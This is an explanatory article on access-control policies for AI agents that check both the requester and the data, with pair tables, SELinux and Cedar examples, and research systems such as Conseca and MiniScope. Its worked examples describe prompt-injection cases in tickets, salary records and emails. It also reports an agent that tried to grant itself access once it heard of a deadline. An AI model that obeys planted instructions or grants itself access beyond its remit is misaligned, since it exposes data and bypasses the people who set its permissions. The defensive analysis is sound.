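# Access-control policies that check both the requester and the data for AI agents

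## What does it mean to check both the requester and the data?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which data. Much of its vocabulary dates from the early 1970s, when engineers had to keep users of a shared computer out of each other's files. Researchers now apply access control to AI agents.

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing software tools, calling them and reading the results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task in which a user asks an agent to find every mention of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary as a text file. The agent does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside software. One call searches the mailbox, others fetch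 the messages, and a last one writes the file. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

Everything an agent reads while working enters the same body of text as the user's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in an email or a web page to change what the agent does. Developers have trained models to ignore such text, but Christodorescu and colleagues classify these methods as best-effort heuristics without guarantees. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it reads, because a tool's documentation contains instructions it needs. An access rule that runs outside the model works whether or not the model detects the injection.

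### The rule and its parts

Each request has a requester, an action and some data. The requester, or "subject" in the access-control literature, is the component that asks for access. The action is what the requester wants to do, such as read or write. Data here includes files, records and other resources a program can act on, such as a mailbox. A policy is the set of rules the system uses to answer requests.

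The policies at issue first sort things into classes. Every requester belongs to a requester domain, such as payroll or support, and every piece of data belongs to a data domain, such as salaries or tickets. Write D(s) for the domain of requester s, and T(o) for the domain of data o. The policy P is a list of triples, each made up of a requester domain, an action and a data domain. The rule is then:

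*Allow the request (s, a, o) only if (D(s), a, T(o)) is in P.*

This is a two-sided check. The system refuses anything that P does not list. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder explain why refusal should be the default. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon complains about, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to allow access that should be blocked, which nobody notices in normal use.

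In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) uses "domain" to mean a context in which a program has certain powers. He chose the word over "sphere", "ring" and "environment" because it had fewer misleading associations. Saltzer and Schroeder use it a little differently, for the set of objects that a user or program can reach directly at a given moment. Neither meaning refers to internet domain names or to a field of knowledge such as medicine, though a designer may well define a domain that covers one field.

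Lampson's paper also describes the access matrix, which underlies the rule. Its rows are domains, and its columns are objects, the individual things that need protection. Each cell lists the rights a domain has over an object, such as "read" and "write". A two-sided check uses the same matrix with the columns merged, so that all salary records share one column. Grouping fifty agents into ten requester domains and a hundred thousand files into twenty data domains reduces the matrix from five million cells to two hundred. Lampson had already pointed out that the unmerged version is wasteful, because a file open to everybody needs an entry for every domain. The drawback of merging is that two records in the same data domain get the same treatment, even if one of them is the chief executive's salary.

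None of this works if a requester can choose its own domain. In the idealised system that Lampson describes, programs communicate only by messages, and the system adds the sender's number to each one. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45, 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. An agent needs something equivalent. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) uses a signed token that states the agent's role. The system should not take the role from the conversation, because anyone can type "I work in payroll".

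### A payroll agent and a support agent

Suppose a company runs two agents. The payroll agent works out pay and leaves notes for colleagues. The support agent answers customers. The company sorts its data into four domains: salaries, tickets (customers' requests for help), shared notes and outbound mail. Outbound mail is an example of a sink, a place where data takes effect or leaves the system, and to write to it is to send a message out of the company. The policy fits in a small grid, or pair table:

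| Requester domain | Salaries | Tickets | Shared notes | Outbound mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | read | none | write | none |
| Support | none | read | read | write |

A manager asks the payroll agent to prepare the pay run, and the agent calls a tool to read an employee's salary record. The requester domain is payroll, the data domain is salaries and the action is read. The cell for payroll and salaries contains "read", so the call is allowed.

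Suppose a customer then files a ticket that tells the support agent to look up the salary table and quote it in its reply. If the agent obeys, it makes the same call that the payroll agent made, but the system refuses because the cell for support and salaries is empty. Nobody has to recognise the ticket as an attack, and the system would also refuse if the agent had made the call through a misunderstanding.

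Two requester domains, two actions and four data domains give sixteen possible triples, and the grid permits five of them. A weaker check, on identity alone, tests who is asking and for what action but ignores the data. Both agents need to read some data and write some data, so an identity check that lets them do their jobs must let both read and write everywhere. It therefore permits all sixteen triples, including those that let the support agent read the salaries.

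Checking only the data's label does better, but it still permits too much. The payroll agent has to read salaries and the support agent has to send mail. Because a label-only check cannot tell the agents apart, it must let both agents do both. The tightest label-only policy under which both agents can still work permits ten triples, twice as many as the grid. Two of the five extra triples are dangerous because they let support read salaries and payroll send mail, so either agent could mail out salaries on its own. The pair table closes those direct routes, but payroll can still copy a salary into a shared note that support then mails.

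Saltzer and Schroeder give an airline example of the same need with human staff. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation clerk so that police requests for it go to the right level of management. Both clerks are legitimate employees who work with the same bookings, so checking only that someone is an employee, or only how the data is labeled, would not be enough to enforce the difference.

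### Why agents need the rule, and why they strain it

Many current systems in effect fill in the whole grid of permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues write that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the task needs them. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) call the usual arrangement all-or-nothing. A user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to give it the entire calendar interface, including the power to read and change every other event. Half a century earlier, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same label to most of the first commercial time-sharing systems.

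MCP does not fill the gap by itself. Uppala says that nothing built into the protocol lets a company hide tools from an agent, or block its calls to them, according to who the agent is or what job it has. This slightly overstates the limitation, since *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points to an MCP authorization specification that authenticates the parties and carries broad grants of access. But the paper also describes those grants as coarse, so someone still has to decide which agent may do what to which records.

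A full grid violates the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in Saltzer and Schroeder's words. They justify the principle mainly on the grounds that it limits the damage an accident or error can cause and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) applies it to the parts of a single agent. A component that only plans may need no tools, and the component that carries out the plan should get only the tool for its current step.

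It is hard to tell which permissions an agent needs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can pick permissions from a list and an analyst can check them against the code. An agent has no such code to read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy allows the agent to open that issue and write in the comment box, and nothing else. If the user then adds, "summarize issue 745 for me", the right policy changes. By then the agent's working text may contain material from strangers, which makes it a poor basis for deriving new permissions. Wiping that text and starting again is safe, but it also erases the agent's record of what it was doing.

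Zhou and Zhang trace the difficulty further back, to the agent's choice of plan. An agent that has to produce a report might process a few approved records on the spot, or it might pull a much larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions even though the task could be done with fewer. They propose that the agent first look for a plan that needs only the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if there is none.

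A fixed pair table avoids most of this by tying permissions to a standing job rather than to the current task. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a payroll agent, whose work hardly changes from month to month, although the agent is still allowed to read everyone's pay when asked about one person's. For a general assistant that books flights and edits code, a table that covers every job it might do comes close to all-or-nothing access again.

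### Reading is one permission, acting is another

Lampson lists destroying or modifying another user's data and reading it without permission as separate harms, and Saltzer and Schroeder add that an intruder can alter information without seeing it. The rule therefore specifies the action separately from the requester and the data. In the example, the payroll agent may write shared notes but not read them.

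Distinguishing between actions on the same data matters more with agents, because they improvise. An agent asked to find a good flight might buy one, and an agent asked to find room in a calendar might delete a meeting. Both examples come from Sharma and Grossman, whose system ties every permission to a resource and an action and checks each action separately. Applications define their own actions, usually read, write and create. Create is separate from write so that an agent can add an event without being able to change or delete existing ones.

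Sending data deserves the same care. Zhou and Zhang write that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Handing the text to an outside service for processing already discloses it. The grid handles this by making outbound mail a separate domain.

Any such scheme has two limits, however finely it divides the actions. First, an agent can use permitted data to infer forbidden data. For example, an agent that may see only this week's calendar can infer next week's meetings from an entry marked "weekly". Second, as Sharma and Grossman plainly state, the check restricts an agent to permitted actions but doesn't ensure that those actions are correct. The support agent may write outbound mail, so it can also send the wrong customer a reply full of mistakes.

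### One rule, several names

The two-sided check has no single agreed name. Operating-system engineers know a version of it as type enforcement, which the Linux security module SELinux uses. Others classify it as mandatory access control or attribute-based access control. These labels overlap because they describe different aspects of a system.

"Mandatory" refers to who can change the rules. Under discretionary control, in Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, the creator of an object may change who has access to it. Under mandatory control, an administrator sets the policy for everyone, and users cannot override it. The difference matters for agents because if the payroll agent could decide who reads the notes it creates, an attacker would only have to persuade it to share them. Sharma and Grossman's design falls in between. Users grant permissions freely, but the agent cannot change them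 without the user's consent, so the policy is effectively mandatory for the agent.

Attribute-based rules take as input the properties of the requester, the resource and sometimes the circumstances. A system can be both attribute-based and mandatory. For example, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent as a mandatory access control framework built on attribute-based access control. SEAgent labels agents, tools and databases, and its policies are rules about those labels.

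You can't tell from the name alone how much a given system checks. Uppala's design is attribute-based and two-sided. A policy file gives each role a set of permitted attributes, each tool has one or more attributes such as "payments" or "analytics", and an agent gets a tool if its role permits at least one of the tool's attributes. But the design checks the tool rather than the data behind it, and the attributes in his tests mark subject areas, not actions. A tool that lists refunds and a tool that issues them would both have the "payments" attribute, so an agent cleared for the first could also use the second.

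## How are the domains drawn and the rules written?

Type enforcement, an early and influential form of the two-sided check, came out of work on the Secure Ada Target, a high-security computer design. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain described it in the *Proceedings of the 8th National Computer Security Conference* (1985), using printing as their example. Every printed page must carry the document's classification at the top and bottom. A program called the labeller adds the marking, and an output program sends the page to the printer. A hostile program must not be able to print an unmarked page or change the marking between the two steps.

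Security designers at the time often ranked data and programs by integrity, meaning how well protected they were against tampering, and stopped information from flowing from a lower rank to a higher one. Boebert and Kain showed that no ranking works for the printer. If marked and unmarked pages have the same rank, the system cannot tell them apart, and a hostile program can strip the markings off. Ranking marked pages lower has the same weakness. If marked pages rank higher, the labeller has to move information upwards, which the policy forbids, so it needs an exemption, and somebody has to prove that no program can abuse it.

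Their alternative drops the ranking and lists the permitted pairs:

| Requester domain | Unmarked pages | Marked pages |
|---|---|---|
| User programs | read, write | none |
| Labeller | read | read, write |
| Output | none | read |

The table shows that only the labeller writes marked pages and that the output program reads only those pages. It cannot show that the labeller picks the right marking. For that, Boebert and Kain relied on a conventional proof about a small program, which had to look up a marking correctly and find the top and bottom of a page. The grid for the payroll and support agents likewise shows that only payroll reads salaries, but nobody can prove that a language model will write only harmless notes.

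The table was the last of three checks in the Secure Ada Target. The machine worked out an initial set of rights from security levels, removed any that the object's access list did not give the user, and then removed any that were missing from the table. The last two checks could only remove rights, so a forgotten entry blocked access.

### From tables to SELinux

Ten years later, in *A Domain and Type Enforcement UNIX Prototype*, Badger, Sterne and colleagues (1995) credited Boebert and Kain with the idea but complained that the tables quickly become too complex to use. In their prototype, administrators wrote policies in a small language instead of filling in tables, and files got their types from their place in the directory tree. One statement could give a type to a directory and everything below it, and a later statement could make an exception for a subdirectory. Because types came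 from a file's location, existing disks needed no new file format.

The sample policy in their paper protects an engineering company. It has separate domains for engineers, project staff and accountants, and the login program checks each person's identity before putting them into one. The policy applies even to processes running as root, the account that can normally do anything on a UNIX machine.

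SELinux brought type enforcement into general use. The US National Security Agency released it in 2000, the Linux kernel has included it since 2003, and Android uses it too. Suppose the payroll program runs on a Linux server. One rule in its policy might be:

```
allow payroll_t salary_t:file { open read getattr };
```

The fields are:

- `allow` grants access. SELinux refuses whatever no rule grants.
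- `payroll_t` is the requester domain, which SELinux attaches to the running process. The ending `_t` is only a naming habit.
- `salary_t` is the data domain, or type, which SELinux attaches to the file.
- `file` is the class of object. This rule covers ordinary files and gives no access to directories or network sockets.
- `{ open read getattr }` lists the actions. `getattr` lets the program see details such as the file's size and owner. The list doesn't include `write`, so the program cannot change a salary.

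A process normally inherits the domain of the process that started it. To get from a launcher's domain into the payroll domain it needs a domain transition, which happens when it runs a particular program:

```
allow launcher_t payroll_exec_t:file { open read getattr execute };
allow payroll_t payroll_exec_t:file entrypoint;
allow launcher_t payroll_t:process transition;
type_transition launcher_t payroll_exec_t:process payroll_t;
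```

The first line lets the launcher run the payroll program. The second, `entrypoint`, makes that program a valid way into the payroll domain. The third lets a process move from the launcher's domain to payroll's, and the fourth makes the move automatic. Without the `entrypoint` requirement, a launcher with permission to make the transition could give payroll's permissions to any program it started. A working policy also needs some routine permissions.

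Boebert and Kain also used transitions to fix the order of work. User programs could call the labeller, which could call the output program, but they could not call the output program directly.

Transitions reliably assign an agent's process to a domain, but they protect less than they do for ordinary software. An ordinary payroll program behaves much the same way every time it starts, but an agent can start from the approved program, enter `payroll_t` correctly, and then take instructions from a malicious document while staying in `payroll_t`.

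### Two lists are not a pair table

A policy can check both the requester and the data on every request and still allow access it shouldn't. Suppose one administrator lists the agents that may use the records database (payroll and support), and another lists the tables that agents may read there (salaries and tickets). Both lists are correct, but if the support agent requests a salary, the database returns it because support is on the first list and salaries is on the second.

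Let *R* be the set of all requester domains and *D* the set of all data domains, and consider a single action, such as reading. Two separate lists are a set *A* of permitted requesters and a set *B* of permitted data. Together they permit the product

*A* × *B* = {(r, d) : r is in *A* and d is in *B*},

which contains every combination. A pair table can be any relation, meaning any subset of *R* × *D*. A product that contains (payroll, salaries) and (support, tickets) must also contain (payroll, tickets) and (support, salaries). The relation {(payroll, salaries), (support, tickets)} leaves those two out, so no pair of lists can express it.

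In the running policy, the shortest read lists that let both agents work are {payroll, support} for requesters and {salaries, tickets, shared notes} for data. These permit six pairs, where the grid permits three. The shortest write lists permit four, where the grid permits two. Because both agents are on both requester lists, checking the requester rules nothing out, and the lists permit the same ten triples in total as a check on the data's label alone.

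A table of requester and data domain pairs can express more policies than two separate lists, and the gap grows quickly with the number of domains. For one action, two requester domains and two data domains allow 16 different tables, 10 of which can be written as two lists. Ten requester domains and twenty data domains allow 2^200 tables, of which only about a billion can be written as two lists.

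The fix is to write rules that each name a requester and the data it may access. Any table of requester-data pairs is a union of small products, for example one per row, so these rules can express whichever pairs the company wants to allow. The error can still return if somebody puts both agents into an "internal agents" group and grants that group access to everything either agent needs.

### Rules that compare attributes

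Pair tables get long when access depends on a match between requester and data. Suppose the company has fifty offices, each with its own payroll agent, and each agent may read only its own office's salaries. A pair table needs fifty requester domains, fifty data domains and fifty entries. An attribute-based policy needs one rule, which allows the read if the agent's office matches the record's office.

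A pair table is an attribute-based policy whose only attributes are the requester domain and the data domain. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a guide to attribute-based policies, Special Publication 800-162.

Systems usually separate the component that decides from the enforcement point, which holds the request until it gets an answer. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the messages between them. This is a draft specification from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation. A request has a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time of day. If the support agent tries to read a salary, the enforcement point might send:

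```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support-01",
                "properties": { "domain": "support" } },
  "action":   { "name": "read" },
  "resource": { "type": "record", "id": "pay-4471",
                "properties": { "domain": "salaries" } },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-10-07T09:30:00Z" }
}
```

The answer is `{ "decision": false }`, and the enforcement point must then block the request.

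The draft specifies the message and leaves the policy language open. It notes that many decision systems store no information of their own and rely on the caller to supply the properties. Such a system cannot detect a false property. If the caller lists the support agent's domain as "payroll", the system will apply the payroll rules to that agent. The caller must therefore take properties, such as the agent's role, from a source that the model cannot alter.

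An enforcement point can put several requests into one message, and by default the decision system evaluates each one separately. If the payroll agent asked in one batch to read a salary and write a shared note, it would get two approvals.

### The running policy in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to Cedar's guide to writing policies, each policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, then names a principal (the requester), an action and a resource, and ends with a semicolon. Optional `when` and `unless` clauses add conditions. The word `in` tests whether something belongs to a group. The grid for the two agents becomes five permits, and the sixth policy is an extra safeguard:

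```
// 1
permit (principal in AgentDomain::"payroll",
        action == Action::"read",
        resource in DataDomain::"salaries");
// 2
permit (principal in AgentDomain::"payroll",
        action == Action::"write",
        resource in DataDomain::"shared_notes");
// 3
permit (principal in AgentDomain::"support",
        action == Action::"read",
        resource in DataDomain::"tickets");
// 4
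permit (principal in AgentDomain::"support",
        action == Action::"read",
        resource in DataDomain::"shared_notes");
// 5
permit (principal in AgentDomain::"support",
        action == Action::"write",
        resource in DataDomain::"outbound_mail");
// 6
forbid (principal, action,
        resource in DataDomain::"salaries")
unless { principal in AgentDomain::"payroll" };
```

Each permit allows every pairing of the requester domains and data domains it lists, and the permits together make up the pair table. A request names an individual agent, such as `Agent::"support-01"`, and separate data lists that agent as a member of the support domain.

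Cedar evaluates every policy against each request's principal, action and resource. According to the Cedar documentation, the answer is Deny if any `forbid` policy is satisfied. Otherwise, the answer is Allow if any `permit` policy is satisfied, and Deny if none is.

| Request | Permit satisfied | Forbid satisfied | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll reads a salary | 1 | none | Allow |
| Payroll sends an email | none | none | Deny, by default |
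| Support reads a salary | none | 6 | Deny |

In the first row, policy 6 covers the resource, but its `unless` clause exempts payroll. In the last row, the request would fail even without policy 6, because no permit covers it. Policy 6 protects against future mistakes. If an administrator adds a seventh policy while debugging that lets support read everything, the support agent's request for a salary will satisfy a permit, but the `forbid` will still override it.

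AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision procedure denies requests by default, lets a forbid policy override any permit policy, and gives the same answer whatever order it evaluates the policies in. The proofs cover only this procedure, so a company can still write incorrect policies that Cedar will enforce as written.

If a policy refers to an attribute that the resource doesn't have, the policy produces an error and Cedar skips it. Skipping a `permit` is safe because it grants nothing, but skipping a `forbid` removes a restriction. Suppose a company forbids access `when { resource.confidential }`, and somebody uploads a file without setting that attribute. Cedar skips the rule, and any broad permit then lets the agent read the file.

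Cedar's designers considered denying every request whenever a policy produces an error. They rejected this because adding one faulty policy could make an application with a hundred working ones refuse everything. Cedar reports the errors, so the application can still choose to refuse. The policy author can also rewrite the rule to forbid access `unless { resource has cleared && resource.cleared }`, which denies access to unlabelled files.

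### How Amazon and Google use such rules

AWS made Cedar rules for agents generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools that checks each request against the company's policies before allowing or denying it. Besides naming the tool, a rule can set conditions on the parameters of the tool call and on the caller's access token, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains. A company could therefore let its support agent use a database tool only if the table parameter is "tickets".

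Administrators can write the rules in plain English, which the service converts to Cedar. Any mistake in the conversion ends up in the policy, so someone who can read Cedar should check the result. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced further checks that look for prompt injection and sensitive data in tool inputs and outputs. Unlike Cedar rules, which need only the facts about the request, these checks have to recognise an attack from its content.

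In Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, which covers Google's agent platform, a rule also lists one or more agents by their verified identities and uses a condition to select a destination, such as another agent, an MCP server or a web address. Each rule allows or denies access, and denials override permissions. The documentation gives the example of a customer support agent that may read support tickets but may not delete or update database records.

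Google's rules can also use a tool's annotations, which include hints that the tool only reads data or may destroy it. Under MCP, the tool's provider supplies these hints, so a rule that allows every "read-only" tool relies on each provider to describe its tool truthfully.

Both products check the requester and the resource, but in Google's rules the resource is usually a tool, server or address. If salaries and tickets sit behind the same search tool, a rule that names only the tool can't separate them. To separate them, the company has to give each data domain its own tool or address. On Amazon's gateway, it can also write conditions on the tool's parameters, but this works only if the parameters show which data the tool will return.

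AWS and Google both let administrators run a policy without enforcing it, so they can read the logs first. SELinux has a similar mode and a companion program that turns logged refusals into new `allow` rules. Creating rules this way is risky with agents, because the log doesn't distinguish tools an agent needs from tools it may have tried because it improvised or because somebody injected an instruction.

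### Who assigns the labels, and what goes wrong

All these rules depend on labels assigned earlier. The requester's label is easier to assign, since whoever deploys an agent knows its job, but it can go out of date. The Cedar guide warns that if Jane leaves and the company later gives the name "jane" to somebody else, the newcomer inherits everything the old policies gave Jane. It recommends unique identifiers that are never reused. The same advice applies when an agent called "support-01" is retired and a new agent could be given its name.

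Data is harder to label because there is more of it and it keeps changing. The easiest method is to label by location, as Badger and colleagues did with directories. This works as long as people put files in the right place and the system recognises a file under any name. AppArmor, another Linux security module, identifies files by their path, so a second path to a protected file can make it accessible. SELinux would still refuse access because its label is attached to the file itself.

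Material from outside usually arrives without a label, so Badger and colleagues assigned a domain to each outside machine or network and treated everything from it accordingly. They also tried attaching labels to network packets. Machines that didn't understand the labels were supposed to ignore them, but one model of Sun workstation crashed, so the team stopped sending labels to machines that might not support them. An agent's company can similarly label all web pages "outside", but it can't expect other people's websites and tools to preserve its labels.

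Some documents contain data that need different labels. Suppose a customer who also works for the company pastes her payslip into a support ticket. Labeling the ticket "tickets" lets the support agent read the payslip and mail it out, while labeling it "salaries" prevents the agent from helping her. The 1995 prototype avoided this problem for network connections by letting different stretches of one connection carry different types. A company could likewise split the ticket and label each part separately, but an agent that is allowed to read both parts can still combine them in one sentence.

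**Summaries.** When the payroll agent writes a note, the pair table treats it as shared because of where the agent put it. The note may contain a salary, but the table doesn't carry over the label of the record the salary came from. Zhou and Zhang point out a related problem, that a summary can blend a manager's approval with facts from other documents, so a later reader can't tell who approved what. They suggest linking each statement in a summary to its evidence and recording which decisions each source may influence. This would help, but the links would also need checking if a model created them.

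**Coarse labels.** Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the credential the system then issues to the agent has no place for the recipient or the content, so it says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service would accept this credential and deliver anything to anyone, even though every component works as designed.

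A tool's labels can become false if its behaviour changes, even when its name and parameters stay the same. Zhou and Zhang mention a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. If an administrator had already labelled it "internal", the policy would keep allowing calls that disclose data. Someone therefore has to review a tool's labels whenever its provider updates it. The labels in Ji and colleagues' SEAgent need the same upkeep.

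### Rules derived from the task

Rules written by administrators are stable and open to inspection, but an administrator cannot foresee every task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting email, which may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong when the messages are work records. Their system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for each task.

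A model writes the policy from the user's request, the tool documentation, and context the developer has marked as trusted. It isn't given the contents of emails or files, where an attacker could leave instructions. For each tool command, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then checks every command the agent proposes. If the code refuses one, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

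In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy forbids deletion and permits sending if the sender matches "alice", the recipient is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". The rule is sensible, but the sender test matches "alice" anywhere in the text, so "malice" would also pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such text patterns are complicated and suggest a simpler language.

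They tested a prototype on twenty tasks involving files and email, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Refused inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

The zero was inevitable, since every task required the agent to change something. Conseca's 12.0 against 12.2 for the permissive policy is more informative, because it suggests that much tighter rules blocked almost no additional work. The security evidence is promising but thinner, since it comes from one planted email and nobody in the test tried to attack the policy writer itself. The email told the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Without a policy, the agent did so even when the user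 had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

Conseca has to trust the policy writer and the context that writer receives. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses and the names of files and folders. The authors note that email addresses and file names can be long enough to hold malicious instructions. If the developer trusts less context, the policy is safer but less accurate. The approach doesn't work for some tasks. If a user says "do what my manager's email asks", a policy writer that can't read the email can't know which actions to permit.

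*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps language models out of the policy. It starts from OAuth, the common standard for letting one application use a person's account in another. Each OAuth permission, called a scope, covers a set of operations. A mail service might have one scope for reading messages and a broader one that also covers sending and deleting. MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive.

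The agent submits a plan that lists the tools it wants to use. MiniScope then solves an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the minimal set of scopes that covers every tool. If the user hasn't yet granted one of those scopes, MiniScope prompts the user for permission, much as a phone does before an app uses the camera. It then checks each call against the granted scopes and keeps the user's passwords and tokens away from the agent.

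Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluation on requests that language models generated for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. When language models picked the permissions instead of the solver, commercial models found the minimal set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. This shows that models are unreliable at the job, but not that the solver's answer is what a user would want, because the benchmark defines "minimal" using the same hierarchy of scopes as the solver. The solver also found six real connectors that requested more access than they needed. MiniScope slowed the agent down by no more than 7%.

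The burden on users varied more. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, people may well start to click "yes" without reading, which would violate MiniScope's assumption that users make sound decisions about permissions.

MiniScope also assumes that each tool does what its specification says. It assumes nothing about the model, which may be under an attacker's control. It therefore guarantees only that every call that goes through falls within the permissions the user has granted. If the user grants permission to send mail, an injected instruction can still use it to send a different message to somebody else. A manipulated agent could also submit a plan with unnecessary tools. MiniScope would compute the minimal permissions for that plan, and only the user could stop that plan.

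A plan may have more than one minimal set of scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their solution is unique. Suppose a plan needs a person's phone number, and two scopes provide it. One also exposes the calendar, and the other the address book. Neither scope contains the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which to grant. The solver still returns one, based on the costs that someone assigned to the scopes.

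Neither evaluation settles whether derived rules are better than an administrator's, because neither included a good policy written by a person for the task. Conseca was compared with two deliberately crude fixed policies, and MiniScope with a language model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that the field has no agreed criteria for judging such mechanisms, and proposes measuring wrongful refusals, the burden on users and delay as well as the attacks prevented. It also warns that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for broader permissions than the user intended.

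The two kinds of rule work well together, and Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine them. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling on each role's permissions, a classifier that narrows them to suit the task, and a ban on certain combinations. The ceiling and the classifier combine like the checks in the Secure Ada Target. If *P* is the administrator's table and *Q* is the policy derived from the task, the system allows only what appears in both. A mistake in *Q* can block useful work or leave the agent with permissions the task doesn't require, but it can't give the agent anything outside *P*.

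Suppose a colleague asks the support agent to summarise today's tickets. *P* lets the agent read tickets, read notes and send mail, and *Q* should contain only reading tickets. If a malicious ticket contains an instruction to email a stranger, the email is blocked because *Q* doesn't include sending mail. If an attacker corrupts *Q* as well, the agent may be able to send the email, but it still can't open the salary table because *P* doesn't allow it.

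## Whose permissions count when an agent acts for someone else?

The pair table gives each agent its own permissions, but an agent usually acts at the request of a person who has permissions too. A payroll agent that can read every salary may take questions from a manager who is allowed to see only her own team's pay. Engineers ran into the same problem long before language models, when a compiler destroyed its owner's billing records.

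### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells the story of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Things went wrong as follows:

1. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare's engineers later made the compiler record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in SYSX.
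3. To let it write that file, they gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user who had learned this name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, so it let the compiler overwrite the bills.

The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". It needed the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one to use. The system allowed a write if either source allowed it.

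Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved this. Hardy points out that the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code, that some users could legitimately send output there, and that BILL was not the only sensitive file. A two-sided check would have protected the bills if Tymshare had put BILL in a billing domain and not listed the compiler as a writer. But the compiler has to write STAT, so the table must allow that, and a user could name STAT as the debugging file and wipe out the statistics.

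Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. Some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user without a capability for BILL could not give one to the compiler.

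### The agent's permissions, the user's, or both

Companies often give an agent a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person and may have very broad permissions. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a product developer, describes a test of an agent that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself, even though nobody had attacked it. If it had been using a shared administrator account, the attempt would have worked, and the log would have shown only the account's name.

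Suppose Dana, a sales manager, may read her own team's salaries, write shared notes and send mail outside the company. She asks the payroll agent to compare her team's pay with that of Omar, an engineer on another team, and to leave a note with the result. Somebody has planted a comment in one of the salary records that tells the agent to mail the figures to an outside address. If the agent follows both Dana and the comment, it attempts four calls:

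| Call | Agent's permissions | Dana's permissions | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the salaries of Dana's team | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read Omar's salary | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mail the figures outside | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Write the figures in shared notes | Allow | Allow | Allow |

If the agent acts under its own identity, Dana learns Omar's salary. The agent is then a confused deputy, because it has used its own permissions for someone who lacks them. If it acts under Dana's identity, Omar's salary is protected, but the agent can do everything Dana can. A comment containing instructions can then make it email her team's salaries outside the company.

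Requiring both the agent and the user to have permission prevents both failures. If *A* is the set of actions the agent may take and *U* is the set the user may take, the system allows only the intersection, *A* ∩ *U*. Tymshare's operating system in effect allowed the union, *A* ∪ *U*.

The last row shows that the intersection still allows writes to shared notes, because Dana and the agent both have that permission. Data can therefore still leave through the support agent's mail.

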